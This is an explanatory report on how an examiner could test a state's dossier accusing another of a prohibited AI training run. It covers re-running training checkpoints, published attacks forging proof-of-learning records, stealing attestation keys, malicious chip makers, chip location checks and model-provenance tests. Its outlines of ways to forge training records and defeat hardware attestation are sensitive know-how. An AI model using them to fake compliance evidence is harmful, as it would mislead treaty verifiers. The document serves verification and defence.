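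Even an honest record won't exactly match a rerun of the same training. Chips round every number, so the order in which they add them can change the answer. With four digits of precision, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 1,001. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that a correct calculation can give different results on different hardware, or even on the same hardware if the chip schedules the work differently.

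Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this noise on small models. For one image classifier, the recomputed weights were about 10^-8 from the originals on the same type of chip and 10^-7 on another type. Training in a common 16-bit format increased the error up to a thousandfold. When the researchers turned off the software's automatic tuning, the error on the same type of chip fell to zero, but the error between types rose to 10^-6. An examiner who set the tolerance on one type of chip could reject an honest record from another. State A says the run used H100s, so the examiner should use H100s too, with the same software versions. The examiner should then set the tolerance by repeating runs known to be honest.

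The examiner can't repeat the whole training run. If the transcript has a thousand intervals, re-running one would take about two hours on 10,000 H100s, or most of a day on 1,000. It would use 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which exceeds the draft treaty's Monitored Threshold, so the examiner would need approval for the test.

An examiner can keep the work manageable by checking a random sample of the intervals. If a share s of the intervals is false, the chance that a sample of k misses every false one is at most (1 − s)^k. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with ten intervals per run.

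| Share of the run invented | Most that should pass, by the formula | Passed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49 percent came from one group of 45 runs, of which 22 passed. Of those 22, 21 passed because none of the ten intervals picked was invented. To catch 95 percent of runs in which a tenth of the intervals are invented, an examiner would need to pick 29 intervals.

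Suppose State A took the real transcript of a lawful run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP and padded it to 3 × 10^25. About 97 percent of the intervals would be false, so checking two intervals would almost certainly expose the forgery. The examiner should choose the intervals only after State A has handed over the whole transcript and the examiner has hashed it. Otherwise, State A could make sure the chosen intervals were real.

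### Attacks on the test since 2021

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed this kind of check so that a company could prove it had trained a model that a thief also claimed. The company would save the model's weights at intervals during training, along with the settings and a list of the data used. A verifier would re-run the intervals in which the weights changed most and accept them if the results fell within a fixed distance of the saved weights. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computation as training the model.

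Zhang, Liu and colleagues refuted that claim within the year. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), they forged training records for small image-recognition models. The forged records passed the test and took less time to produce than honest training did, even on a slower chip.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), several of whom had proposed the test, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that Zhang's forgeries worked only with certain settings, which a verifier could change. Their own forgeries worked across settings and took almost no computation, and one kind passed even when the verifier re-ran every interval. They blamed the fixed tolerance and the rule of checking the largest changes first. They concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better theory of how deep learning finds solutions. The examiner should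 give no weight to a report from State A that its transcript passed the 2021 test.

Choi and colleagues assumed a better-resourced forger, who might use more computation than the original run did, which is the right assumption when the forger is a state. They added two safeguards. The first ties the starting weights and the order of the data to a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different order, so a forger can't choose a convenient one. This works only if the trainer adopted the rule beforehand. A secret project might not have, so the rule's absence from State A's transcript would not prove that the transcript was forged.

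The second safeguard works on ordinary transcripts. A model that has just trained on a piece of text predicts it slightly better than similar text it has never seen. For a piece of text d and weights W,

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d.

M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d and then fade. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't train on d at the point recorded in the transcript. If the traces of all earlier data vanish at one checkpoint, someone may have joined two runs, and a few random re-runs could easily miss the join.

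Testing 1 percent of the data this way and checking the data's order took 1.3 percent as much computation as the training. In experiments on language models of up to a billion weights, the methods countered all the practical attacks published by then. They would still miss small additions of data, and the rule about data order doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

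Suliman and colleagues studied a different fraud, in which someone keeps the real checkpoints but lies about the data used to train them. State A might, for example, swap recent documents into a stolen transcript to make an old run look new. When existing attacks replaced a whole batch of data, the error was usually at least 10,000 times the hardware noise, or about 100 times in the noisiest number format. Replacing one item in a hundred sometimes produced an error no larger than the noise. Re-running would therefore expose wholesale substitution but might miss a few altered documents.

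*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared gradients, the directions in which each batch of data pushes the weights, and set the tolerance from honest runs on ten different chips. The method caught every attack tested and wrongly rejected at most 1.1 percent of honest work. A new attack beat each of three older methods, including proof-of-learning and the memorisation approach, in at least one setting. Since those methods were beaten, an examiner should expect someone to find a way around this one too.

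A failed re-run is more informative than a successful one once the examiner has ruled out innocent causes. For example, State A's copy might lack the optimiser state, a set of running averages that the software needs to resume training properly. The examiner should ask for the missing parts and try again before calling the transcript false.

### A real run with the wrong name on it

All of these tests check only whether the training happened. If State A trains a model in its own data centre and attributes the run to State B, every interval will reproduce, the memorisation will appear in the right places, and the loss curve will be real. Only the name, the place and perhaps the dates will be false. Better re-execution cannot detect this, because the training recorded in the transcript did take place.

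The 10,000 H100s needed for such a forgery would cost over $300 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues used, though State A might already own them. State A would also be breaking the treaty itself. A run just over the limit would need only about a thirtieth of the computation. State A might not have to train anything, because dozens of models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and a company under its control may still have the transcript of one. The examiner should check whether the training data stops long before 1 March and whether the final weights match a known model.

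The hardware noise may also help. If the transcript reproduces exactly on another type of chip but not on H100s, State A is wrong about the hardware. Nobody seems to have tried this as a forensic test, and it could identify only the type of chip, not its owner.

State A's possession of the transcript is itself suspicious. Jia and colleagues treated possession of the full record as evidence of who had trained a model, which would make State A the most likely trainer here. A spy could have stolen the transcript, but State A would then have to explain how hundreds of terabytes left State B's data centre, and the network records there should contain some trace of the transfer.

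### Hashes lodged before the accusation

State B could largely close this gap by committing to its records before anyone accuses it. The records that *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes for catching hidden training runs could also protect an innocent state. In that system, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and developers keep their training transcripts and must match each snapshot's hash to one of them.

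Suppose State B's operator had submitted hashes of its scheduler logs and checkpoints every night since January. When State A produced its transcript, the examiner would compare the hashes of the transcript's checkpoints with those submitted. If none matched, either the run took place elsewhere or State B had left it out of its records. To decide which, the examiner would add up the chip time in the hashed records. If they accounted for more than 97 percent of the available chip time, too little would remain for a prohibited run.

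State B could have committed to false records of lawful work, so the examiner would also re-run a random sample of the recorded work. The alleged run would have filled almost all of the chips' time, so if it was real, nearly every record would be false and re-running a few would reveal it. A run just over the limit would have taken about 3 percent of the time, and the examiner would need to re-run about 90 records for a 95 percent chance of catching it.

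An operator that makes its own commitments can leave things out. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states, proposes putting devices on the network cables to hash all the traffic. The other side would receive only the hashes and could later demand a random selection of the data behind them. If the operator couldn't produce data that matched a hash, it would fail outright. But if a re-run gave the wrong answer, the cause could be a false declaration, a technical fault or faulty checking software. The draft calls for the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate such cases, but doesn't specify a procedure.

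None of this covers an undeclared site. Commitments also don't protect State B from an intruder who plants a file before the nightly hash, because State B would then commit to the forgery too.

### Wrong dates and planted files

Even if the examiner has only a text log and the disk it came from, ordinary computer forensics can help. Two criminal cases suggest this, though only by analogy, since neither involved AI.

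In 2010 the Turkish newspaper Taraf published documents about Sledgehammer, an alleged plan by army officers to overthrow the government in 2003. The main evidence was a set of Word files on compact discs, with internal dates in 2003. Arsenal Consulting, an American forensics company working for the defence, found that the files referred to the Calibri typeface and to a file format, both of which Microsoft introduced with Office 2007. The economists Pınar Doğan, the lead defendant's daughter, and Dani Rodrik, her husband, also found that the files listed organisations under names those organisations adopted only after 2003.

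The prosecution relied on Turkey's state research institute, TÜBİTAK, which had found the dates on the discs consistent with 2003. But those dates came from a computer's clock, which anyone can set. The discs also contained traces of software from after 2003. Some defenders of the case suggested that the plotters had updated the plan later, but that wouldn't explain the traces, because the discs themselves were supposedly written in 2003. The court convicted more than 300 officers in 2012. In 2014 the Constitutional Court ruled that the trial had violated their rights, partly because of how the judges had handled the digital evidence, and a retrial acquitted the defendants in 2015.

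A training log can also expose a forgery, because it often lists the versions of the software libraries and chip drivers in use. If a log attributed to State A is dated March but lists a driver released that June, either the date or the whole log is false. Finding no such error is only weak evidence that the log is real, since a careful forger would use software released before the log's supposed date.

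The Bhima Koregaon case in India concerned files on the defendants' own computers. After violence near the village of that name in January 2018, police arrested activists, lawyers and academics, and said that letters on the laptop of one of them, Rona Wilson, discussed a plot to kill the prime minister. Arsenal, again working for the defence, examined a copy of the disk and reported in 2021 that an intruder had controlled the laptop for 22 months with commercially available malware and had placed at least ten incriminating letters in a hidden folder. Arsenal found no sign that anyone had opened the letters on the laptop, and found that they were created in a newer version of Word than the one installed there.

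India's National Investigation Agency rejected the report, saying a police laboratory had found no malware. Three outside experts consulted by the Washington Post considered Arsenal's conclusions sound. The Bombay High Court released Wilson on bail in January 2025 because of the long delay in bringing him to trial, but did not decide whether the letters were genuine.

If inspectors find State A's training log on State B's server, the examiner should ask for a complete copy of the disk and look for other traces that a real run would have left. The scheduler should list a matching job, and an account should have logged in to start it. The training program should have written the log gradually over 90 days. A log that arrived all at once, through a remote connection, on a server with no checkpoints or training code was probably planted or copied from somewhere else. An intruder with full control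 of the server could also fake some of these traces, but a log signed by the chips would be harder to fake.

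## Signed chip reports and telemetry

State A's fourth exhibit is a set of attestation reports. Suppose there are 10,000, one for each H100, all dated 15 April. Producing a chip's signature requires the chip's private key, so these reports are harder to fabricate than a training log. The examiner can therefore check the signatures without relying on State A, but it is harder to work out what a valid signature proves about State B.

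### How a chip identifies itself

Attestation usually takes five steps.

1. At the factory, the maker puts a private key in the chip, which should never leave it. The maker also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain model.
2. When the system starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads. These hashes are called measurements.
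3. The verifier, who wants to check the chip, sends it a long random number, called the challenge.
4. The chip puts the challenge and the measurements into a report and signs it with its private key.
5. The verifier uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature, then follows a chain of further certificates up to one that the maker has published. The verifier also compares the measurements with those of known software.

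The challenge shows that the report is new. A 256-bit random number has about 10^77 possible values, so the chip can't have prepared its answer before the verifier chose the number.

Nvidia's chips produce such reports in a protected mode called confidential computing, which stops a data centre's operator from reading or altering a customer's work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the verifier checks reports from both the server's main processor and the AI chip. The AI chip releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the checks succeed.

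A server in this mode therefore has an ordinary reason to produce reports, but a government training a secret model in its own data centre has little need for protection from the operator. The examiner should ask who requested the reports and why anyone kept all 10,000.

The protected mode should also have affected the training log. Asad and Grunseid tested a server with eight B200s, a later Nvidia chip, and found that the mode slowed training by 10 to 13 percent. It also switched off the tools engineers use to time a chip's work in detail. If H100s behave the same way and State A's training log contains detailed timings for 15 April, the log and the reports can't both describe the same machines.

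### Telemetry without a signature

Ordinary telemetry has none of these protections. If 10,000 chips each record their power draw once a minute for 90 days, the file will contain about 1.3 billion readings, but a short program could invent them all. An unsigned file doesn't show which chip a reading came from, or whether it came from a chip at all.

The examiner can compare the total with the site's electricity meter and look for copied stretches. A utilisation reading of 98 percent wouldn't contradict State A's figure of 40 percent, because chip telemetry usually measures the share of time a chip was busy, not the share of its peak speed it reached. A genuine reading can also mislead. Asad and Grunseid found that programs run earlier on a chip could leave it showing 100 percent utilisation while doing less work and drawing more power.

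An operator can sign its telemetry files, but the signature wouldn't show that the readings were accurate.

### What a valid report leaves open

If all 10,000 signatures are valid, the examiner knows that someone used 10,000 keys certified by Nvidia to sign statements about software. The reports don't show where the chips were, who controlled them or what work they did after starting up. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that even a known location reveals little about who is using a chip or for what, since a chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

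The measurements cover the software that the machine loaded at launch, much of which is the same for training and inference. A more ambitious report could cover the computation itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes certificates showing that a particular output came from running a particular program on a particular input. If the program trained a model and the output included a hash of the finished weights, the certificate would be strong evidence that training took place.

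A signed report would still not show that the program's input was true. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report from a website. The hardware can certify which site the report came from, but not that it rained. Similarly, State A could run a genuine training program with a settings file that names a State B project, and the hardware would certify the result.

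### Recorded reports and other owners' chips

State A's reports answer challenges that someone else chose. If State A had chosen the challenges itself, it could have collected the signatures in any month and dated them 15 April.

A recorded report can be good evidence of the date it was signed if two conditions are met. The challenge must include a random number that a public service first released on that date, so the report can't have been signed earlier. Someone must also have given the report's hash to a neutral party soon afterwards, so it can't have been signed much later. A spy who copied files from State B would probably have done neither, so the lack of such proof doesn't show that State A is lying.

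State A could also produce valid reports without breaking any security. It could challenge H100s that it owns and present their answers as State B's. Every signature would be correct, because a chip's certificate identifies the chip and not its owner. State A would need 10,000 real chips to supply 10,000 different identities this way, but it or a cloud company it controls may already have them.

### Keys taken from trusted machines

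Attestation is secure only if the private key stays inside the hardware. In 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that this assumption is weaker than many users had thought. Chuang, Seto and colleagues used equipment costing less than $1,000 to obtain signing keys from servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They needed physical access, but the Intel machines had the status "UpToDate", so a verifier would have had no reason to distrust them.

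Their results varied by manufacturer. With an Intel key, they could sign any report, including a false one that an unprotected machine was protected. For Nvidia, they presented a genuine report from another computer's chip as their own, which let them pass Nvidia's check while running AI work without protection. On AMD's system, they took signing keys from a program in a protected environment, which is a serious breach but not the same as forging AMD's own attestation reports.

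Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its protections. AMD said the same, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. That is reasonable for most cloud customers, whose provider guards the building. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes the technology as protecting work even from attackers who control all of a system's software. But in a dispute between states, the owner of the machines may be trying to deceive the verifier. The problem will last for some time, because Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that no update could repair the processors already in use.

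State A could frame State B more convincingly with keys from State B's servers than with keys from its own. A key from one of its own servers would let State A lie about that server's software, but the report should still identify that server. A bribed repair technician might obtain keys from State B's servers, and reports signed with them would point to State B's real machines. Tampering with all 1,250 servers would be hard to hide, however, so reports from a few servers are weaker evidence than reports from all of them.

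### When the accuser hosts the chip maker

Even without access to anyone's server, a chip maker could produce false reports with valid signatures. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, lists what users of attestation must take on trust, including that the maker built the chip as described and doesn't know the chip's keys. Bellemare calls this the malicious manufacturer problem and quotes a warning that a single malicious employee could compromise a component used in many products.

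A maker that had secretly kept copies of the chips' keys could sign as any chip it had sold, including State B's. Without copies, it could still generate a new key, certify it as belonging to an H100 that never existed, and sign whatever it wanted. The signature and the certificate chain would both pass, because the verifier's only test of whether a chip is genuine is the maker's certificate.

No chip maker is known to have done this. But if State A were the United States, it would have legal power over Nvidia, and State B would have good reason to reject a finding that relied on Nvidia's certificates alone. Chinese officials have warned the company against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities" in its chips, according to Vietnam Star. Nvidia has said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes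 potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)), but that statement is about the chips and wouldn't rule out a false certificate. If State B hosts the maker, State A would have the same reason for doubt, because the maker could certify a prohibited run as lawful work.

Bellemare proposes deriving each key from tiny, random differences between chips, which the maker can't predict or control, and using open designs that outsiders can compare with the finished chip under a microscope. These research proposals would make it harder for the maker to keep copies of keys, but the maker could still sign a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist and fool a verifier who accepts any certificate with the maker's signature.

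As a simpler safeguard against imaginary chips, the maker could give a neutral body a list of its new certificates every month. A certificate created later for State A's dossier would not be on the list. The maker could add spare identities to the list in advance, so the neutral body would need to compare it with the output of the factory, which in Nvidia's case is owned by another company.

### Checking where a chip is

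Location checks could show that a chip wasn't where State A said it was. In the most promising method, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 1 millisecond, the chip must be within about 100 kilometres. The operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal's speed allows. Servers in several places narrow the area further.

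If State A's chips were 1,000 kilometres from State B's data centre, their replies would take at least 10 milliseconds to reach a server next to the data centre. State A couldn't pass them off as State B's chips without moving them, or a machine holding their keys, much closer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found this timing method less precise than GPS but harder to spoof, and Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) notes that developers have demonstrated it on H100s.

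*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET at Georgetown University, recommended a central system of timed checks, backed by physical inspections, as the most robust and feasible approach, but warned of significant shortcomings. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which isn't enough to distinguish neighbouring data centres. An error of a third of a millisecond in the round trip through fibre would shift the result by about 20 miles.

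Existing checks are meant to stop smuggling, and most chips don't have them. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require non-US cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026)). The tool already monitored more than 100,000 chips. It estimates their location from server telemetry and communication delays (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026)).

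Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News also reports that the tool's signed reports work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which are newer than the H100. H100s can produce attestation reports in their own protected mode, but if State A says its H100 reports came from Fleet Intelligence, the examiner should ask how.

American law doesn't yet require location checks. The Chip Security Act, which would require anti-smuggling safeguards on exported AI chips, passed a House committee in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Even if the Act passes, it may not lead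 to timed checks. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) notes that the House committee's text treats them as one option among several, along with periodic site audits, and gives the government up to a year to impose a requirement.

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that Nvidia could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

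A location check would be most useful for assessing State A's dossier if it had been done during the alleged run, since a new check shows only where a chip is now. CSET recommends that a certified third party operate the servers for these checks to avoid conflicts of interest, but the American export-control agency would certify that party, and a treaty would need an operator that both states trusted. If State A had access to the tracking data, it would also know which chips were in State B and could name them in a false report.

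### Testing State A's reports

The most useful test is for inspectors to send a random number of their own to every chip at State B's site and compare the identities in the replies with those in the dossier. If nearly all match, State A's reports came from State B's chips or from someone with access to their keys. If none match, State B may have replaced the chips since April, but swapping 10,000 chips would leave shipping and repair records.

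The inspectors need to be in the building, because State B could forward their challenges to chips elsewhere. They can switch off a server and check that its eight chips stop answering. As with re-running training intervals, they can test a random sample. If a tenth of the servers were somewhere else, a sample of about 30 would very probably include at least one of them. This test confirms which chips are on the site today, but it doesn't show what software they ran in April.

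The other tests depend on how State A might have obtained the reports.

| Possible origin of the reports | Do the signatures pass? | What could expose the deception |
|---|---|---|
| State A typed them | No | The signature check |
| State A's own chips signed them | Yes | A fresh challenge at State B's site; records of who owns the chips |
| State A used a key from one of its servers | Yes | The same server identity in many reports |
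| State A used keys stolen from State B's servers | Yes | Records of who had access to the servers; other records of the same machines' work |
| The chip maker helped State A | Yes | Certificate lists lodged earlier; a fresh challenge, if the chips are imaginary |

Software can search for repeated identities in seconds. A chip can appear in several reports from different days, but it can't be in two servers at once. If State A had supplied reports from throughout the 90 days, they should have contained slightly more than 10,000 identities, because the operator would have replaced some failed chips.

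Makers also publish revocation lists of keys and certificates that verifiers should no longer trust, such as stolen keys. A report signed with a key that the maker had revoked before 15 April deserves little weight. A key's absence from the list is much less informative, since Chuang and colleagues took keys from machines in good standing. The examiner should save a dated copy of the list when the dossier arrives, in case a maker under State A's influence changes it during the dispute.

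Sales records can sometimes link a chip's identity to its owner, but the maker's records may end before the final buyer. Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into servers and supply the data centres, as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 (Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026)). Huang also acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026)). A record of a sale to a company in another country therefore wouldn't prove that State B never had the chip. State A would find it much harder to explain why a chip in its dossier also appeared in its own treaty declaration, at one of its own data centres, on 15 April.

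## Leaked model weights

State A's fifth exhibit is a weights file, which it describes as the finished model. The examiner needs to find out whether the model works as State A says, how much computation it took, whether somebody derived it from an existing model, and who trained it, where and when. The examiner can check whether it works in an afternoon, but the file alone is almost never enough to establish who trained it, where and when, which is the finding that would incriminate State B.

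### Running the model

The model's 400 billion weights take up 800 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the examiner can run the model on two servers with eight chips each. That is 16 H100-equivalents, the most the draft treaty allows in one place without monitoring.

Random weights in the right format would produce gibberish, so if the model answers sensibly for a few minutes, somebody trained it. To check whether it is as capable as State A says, the examiner should write new questions, because the answers to published tests may have been in the training data.

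The examiner can also compare the file with the training log. If the log ends with a loss of 1.8 and the model has a loss of 2.3 on the same text, the two may come from different runs. The examiner should first rule out an innocent explanation. Developers usually train a finished model further to make it a useful assistant, and this can raise its loss on ordinary text.

### Estimating the computation

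As a formula, the estimate of six operations per weight for every word fragment, or token, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the total FLOP, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens that the model read in training. For each token, the software multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. State A's figures give

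6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The examiner can count the weights in the file but has to rely on State A for the number of tokens, and the answer depends heavily on that number.

| Tokens read by a model with 400 billion weights | Total FLOP | Compared with the limit of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 9.6 × 10^23 | Just under |
| 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.4 times |
| 13 trillion | 3.1 × 10^25 | 31 times |

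All three runs would produce files of the same size, because training overwrites the same 400 billion numbers at every step. The final values include no record of how many steps were run.

A large number of weights doesn't show that anyone trained a model of that size from scratch, because developers sometimes build a large model out of a small one and then continue training it, which they call upcycling. *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) lists several examples, including a Chinese model with 57 billion weights that began as one with 7 billion. Another, SOLAR-10.7B, was built from the first 24 and the last 24 layers of a smaller model, with the middle layers used twice.

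### Good performance and distillation

The examiner can't reliably infer the leaked model's training compute from its ability. Even if every known model that does as well took at least 10^25 FLOP, the leaked model may have taken less, because a well-known method already reaches the same ability with less compute.

In distillation, a developer trains a model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). The student benefits from the computation that someone else has already done to train the teacher. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has described the method as a way to acquire capabilities in less time and at lower cost. Training a student with 400 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of a teacher's output would take about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the limit,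 and the student might do much better on tests than other models trained with so little computation. Good performance therefore gives only a loose lower bound on the computation used, which is enough to rule out a trivial training run but not a lawful one.

The United States and China dispute how much distillation contributes to real models. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) identifies them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. CyberScoop reports that the companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts and platforms.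 *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that China dismissed the accusation the next day.

In February, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. In April, a White House memo made a similar accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the presidential adviser Michael Kratsios also doubted whether distilled models would keep their abilities as companies got better at detecting distillation.

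These request counts can show that somebody collected a model's answers, and account records may help to show who, but the counts don't show how much a Chinese model gained from the answers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 13 trillion in State A's alleged run, though a small set of good examples late in training can change a model considerably.

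State B might even defend itself by admitting that it distilled the model from a rival's, since copying the rival model's answers would explain a strong model without a prohibited run. The examiner could then ask the rival model's developer for its records of the requests. If that developer were in State A, State A would have a reason to withhold them.

### Testing whether two models are related

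The third question, about descent, has much better tests, and its answer affects which limit applies. Under the draft treaty, anybody may keep a large model from before the ban but may not train it further with more than 10^23 FLOP. If State A's file is a modified version of an old public model, State A has to show that somebody exceeded that lower limit, which would take about 42 billion tokens for a model with 400 billion weights.

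The tests rely on the random numbers that every model starts from. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, each with its own weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, so two models that started from different random numbers should not have similar units in the same positions. But further training changes a model's units gradually and leaves them in the same positions.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. The software pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. With five units, unrelated models would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching perfectly. With thousands of units in each of dozens of layers, even a rough match can be almost impossible to get by chance. The test reports a p-value, the probability of a match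 at least this close if the models were unrelated.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 public models of the same design. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a computer's usual number format. One model had been trained on 750 billion tokens beyond its parent's training, over a third of the number used to train the parent. For unrelated models trained in the ordinary way, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an examiner who calls a pair related only when the p-value is below one in a million will mistake one unrelated pair in a million for a related one.

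They also tested Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, and found that it was related to Meta's public model Llama 2. The same test could show within hours that State A's "secret" model started out as a public one.

Renumbering the units would defeat this first test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test, which compares two sets of weights that anyone disguising a model would have to renumber together. It still recognised a model after they had replaced and retrained its layers one at a time, and it did not flag an unusual number of the 141 unrelated pairs. The second test has no mathematical guarantee, so its p-values are less trustworthy than those of the first.

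Zhang's method compares the weights that represent each model's vocabulary. It classified every pair in a public benchmark correctly, and an ordinary PC can run it within an hour. Zhang also trained four small models, using two random starting points and two sets of data. The method matched models that shared a starting point, but not models that shared only their data. This is reassuring, because two honest developers may well use the same public text. But two models could appear related without any copying if their developers used the same software, model design and starting number for the random number generator.

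The evidence is weaker if the examiner can only send questions to one of the models, as when a company offers it as an online service. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave pairs of models the same random prompts and counted how often they chose the same next token. They concluded that one model was derived from another only if the two agreed significantly more often than the suspected derivative agreed with any of a set of unrelated control models. In tests on more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the relationships they reported were real, and they found 80 to 90 percent of the real relationships. Their largest models had 4 billion weights, a hundredth as many as State A's, and they didn't test whether someone who knew the method could evade it.

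The examiner may have hundreds of candidate parents to check. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that looks for a candidate significantly more similar to the suspect model than expected, sets it aside, and repeats the search until no remaining candidate stands out. The candidates set aside form a short list that should include every true relative with a probability the examiner chooses in advance. But no method can find a parent that isn't among the candidates, and the parent might be a model that State A never released.

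These results also support only narrow conclusions. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher because the student started from its own random weights. Their tests can't tell whether one model is another's parent, child or sibling. Zhang likewise leaves the question of who copied whom to other evidence, such as dates.

### Matching a model to its training order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes another test, which looks for traces of the order in which a model was trained on its data. Like the method of Choi and colleagues, it relies on the way a model's memory of training text fades, but it needs no checkpoints from the run. The method is named after the palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of erased writing remain under the new text.

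To use it, the examiner needs a list of training texts in the order the original developer used them. The examiner measures how well the suspect model predicts each text, then checks whether it tends to predict later texts better. If the developer shuffled the data randomly, as is usual, an unrelated model should show no such trend. The trend in a related model is faint, with correlations of 0.001 to 0.1, but it becomes clear with enough texts.

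Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had derived from two public families. The p-value was at most 10^-8 in all but six cases. The method also exposed the mislabelling of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a public model that researchers often use. According to its documentation, the developers removed duplicate texts from the training data, but the test showed, with a p-value of 10^-60, that the model had almost certainly been trained on the version with duplicates.

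An examiner could use the same test to link State A's weights file to its training transcript, if State A supplies one. The test needs much less computation than re-running saved checkpoints, though it checks less. It could also show that the file came from another company's model, if that company revealed the order of its training texts. Developers may refuse because of copyright or competition, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only some texts, such as Wikipedia articles.

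The guarantee against false alarms depends on the order being real. Someone who already had the model could invent an order that fitted it. The examiner should therefore accept an order only if its owner deposited a hash of it before the dispute, or if independent records confirm it.

### False claims of ownership

State A might also try to connect the file to State B by claiming that one of State B's public chatbots descends from it. That claim could rest on a false match between two unrelated models.

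Liu and Zhang (2023) studied this problem in disputes over stolen models, in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*. They found that most ownership tests were designed to catch a dishonest suspect, and that the designers had paid less attention to dishonest accusers. In many of these tests, the accuser supplies inputs on which a copied model should behave in a distinctive way. Liu and Zhang found inputs that also produced this behaviour in models that were not copies. Their false claims succeeded under every test that fitted the paper's general description of such schemes, and also against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service.

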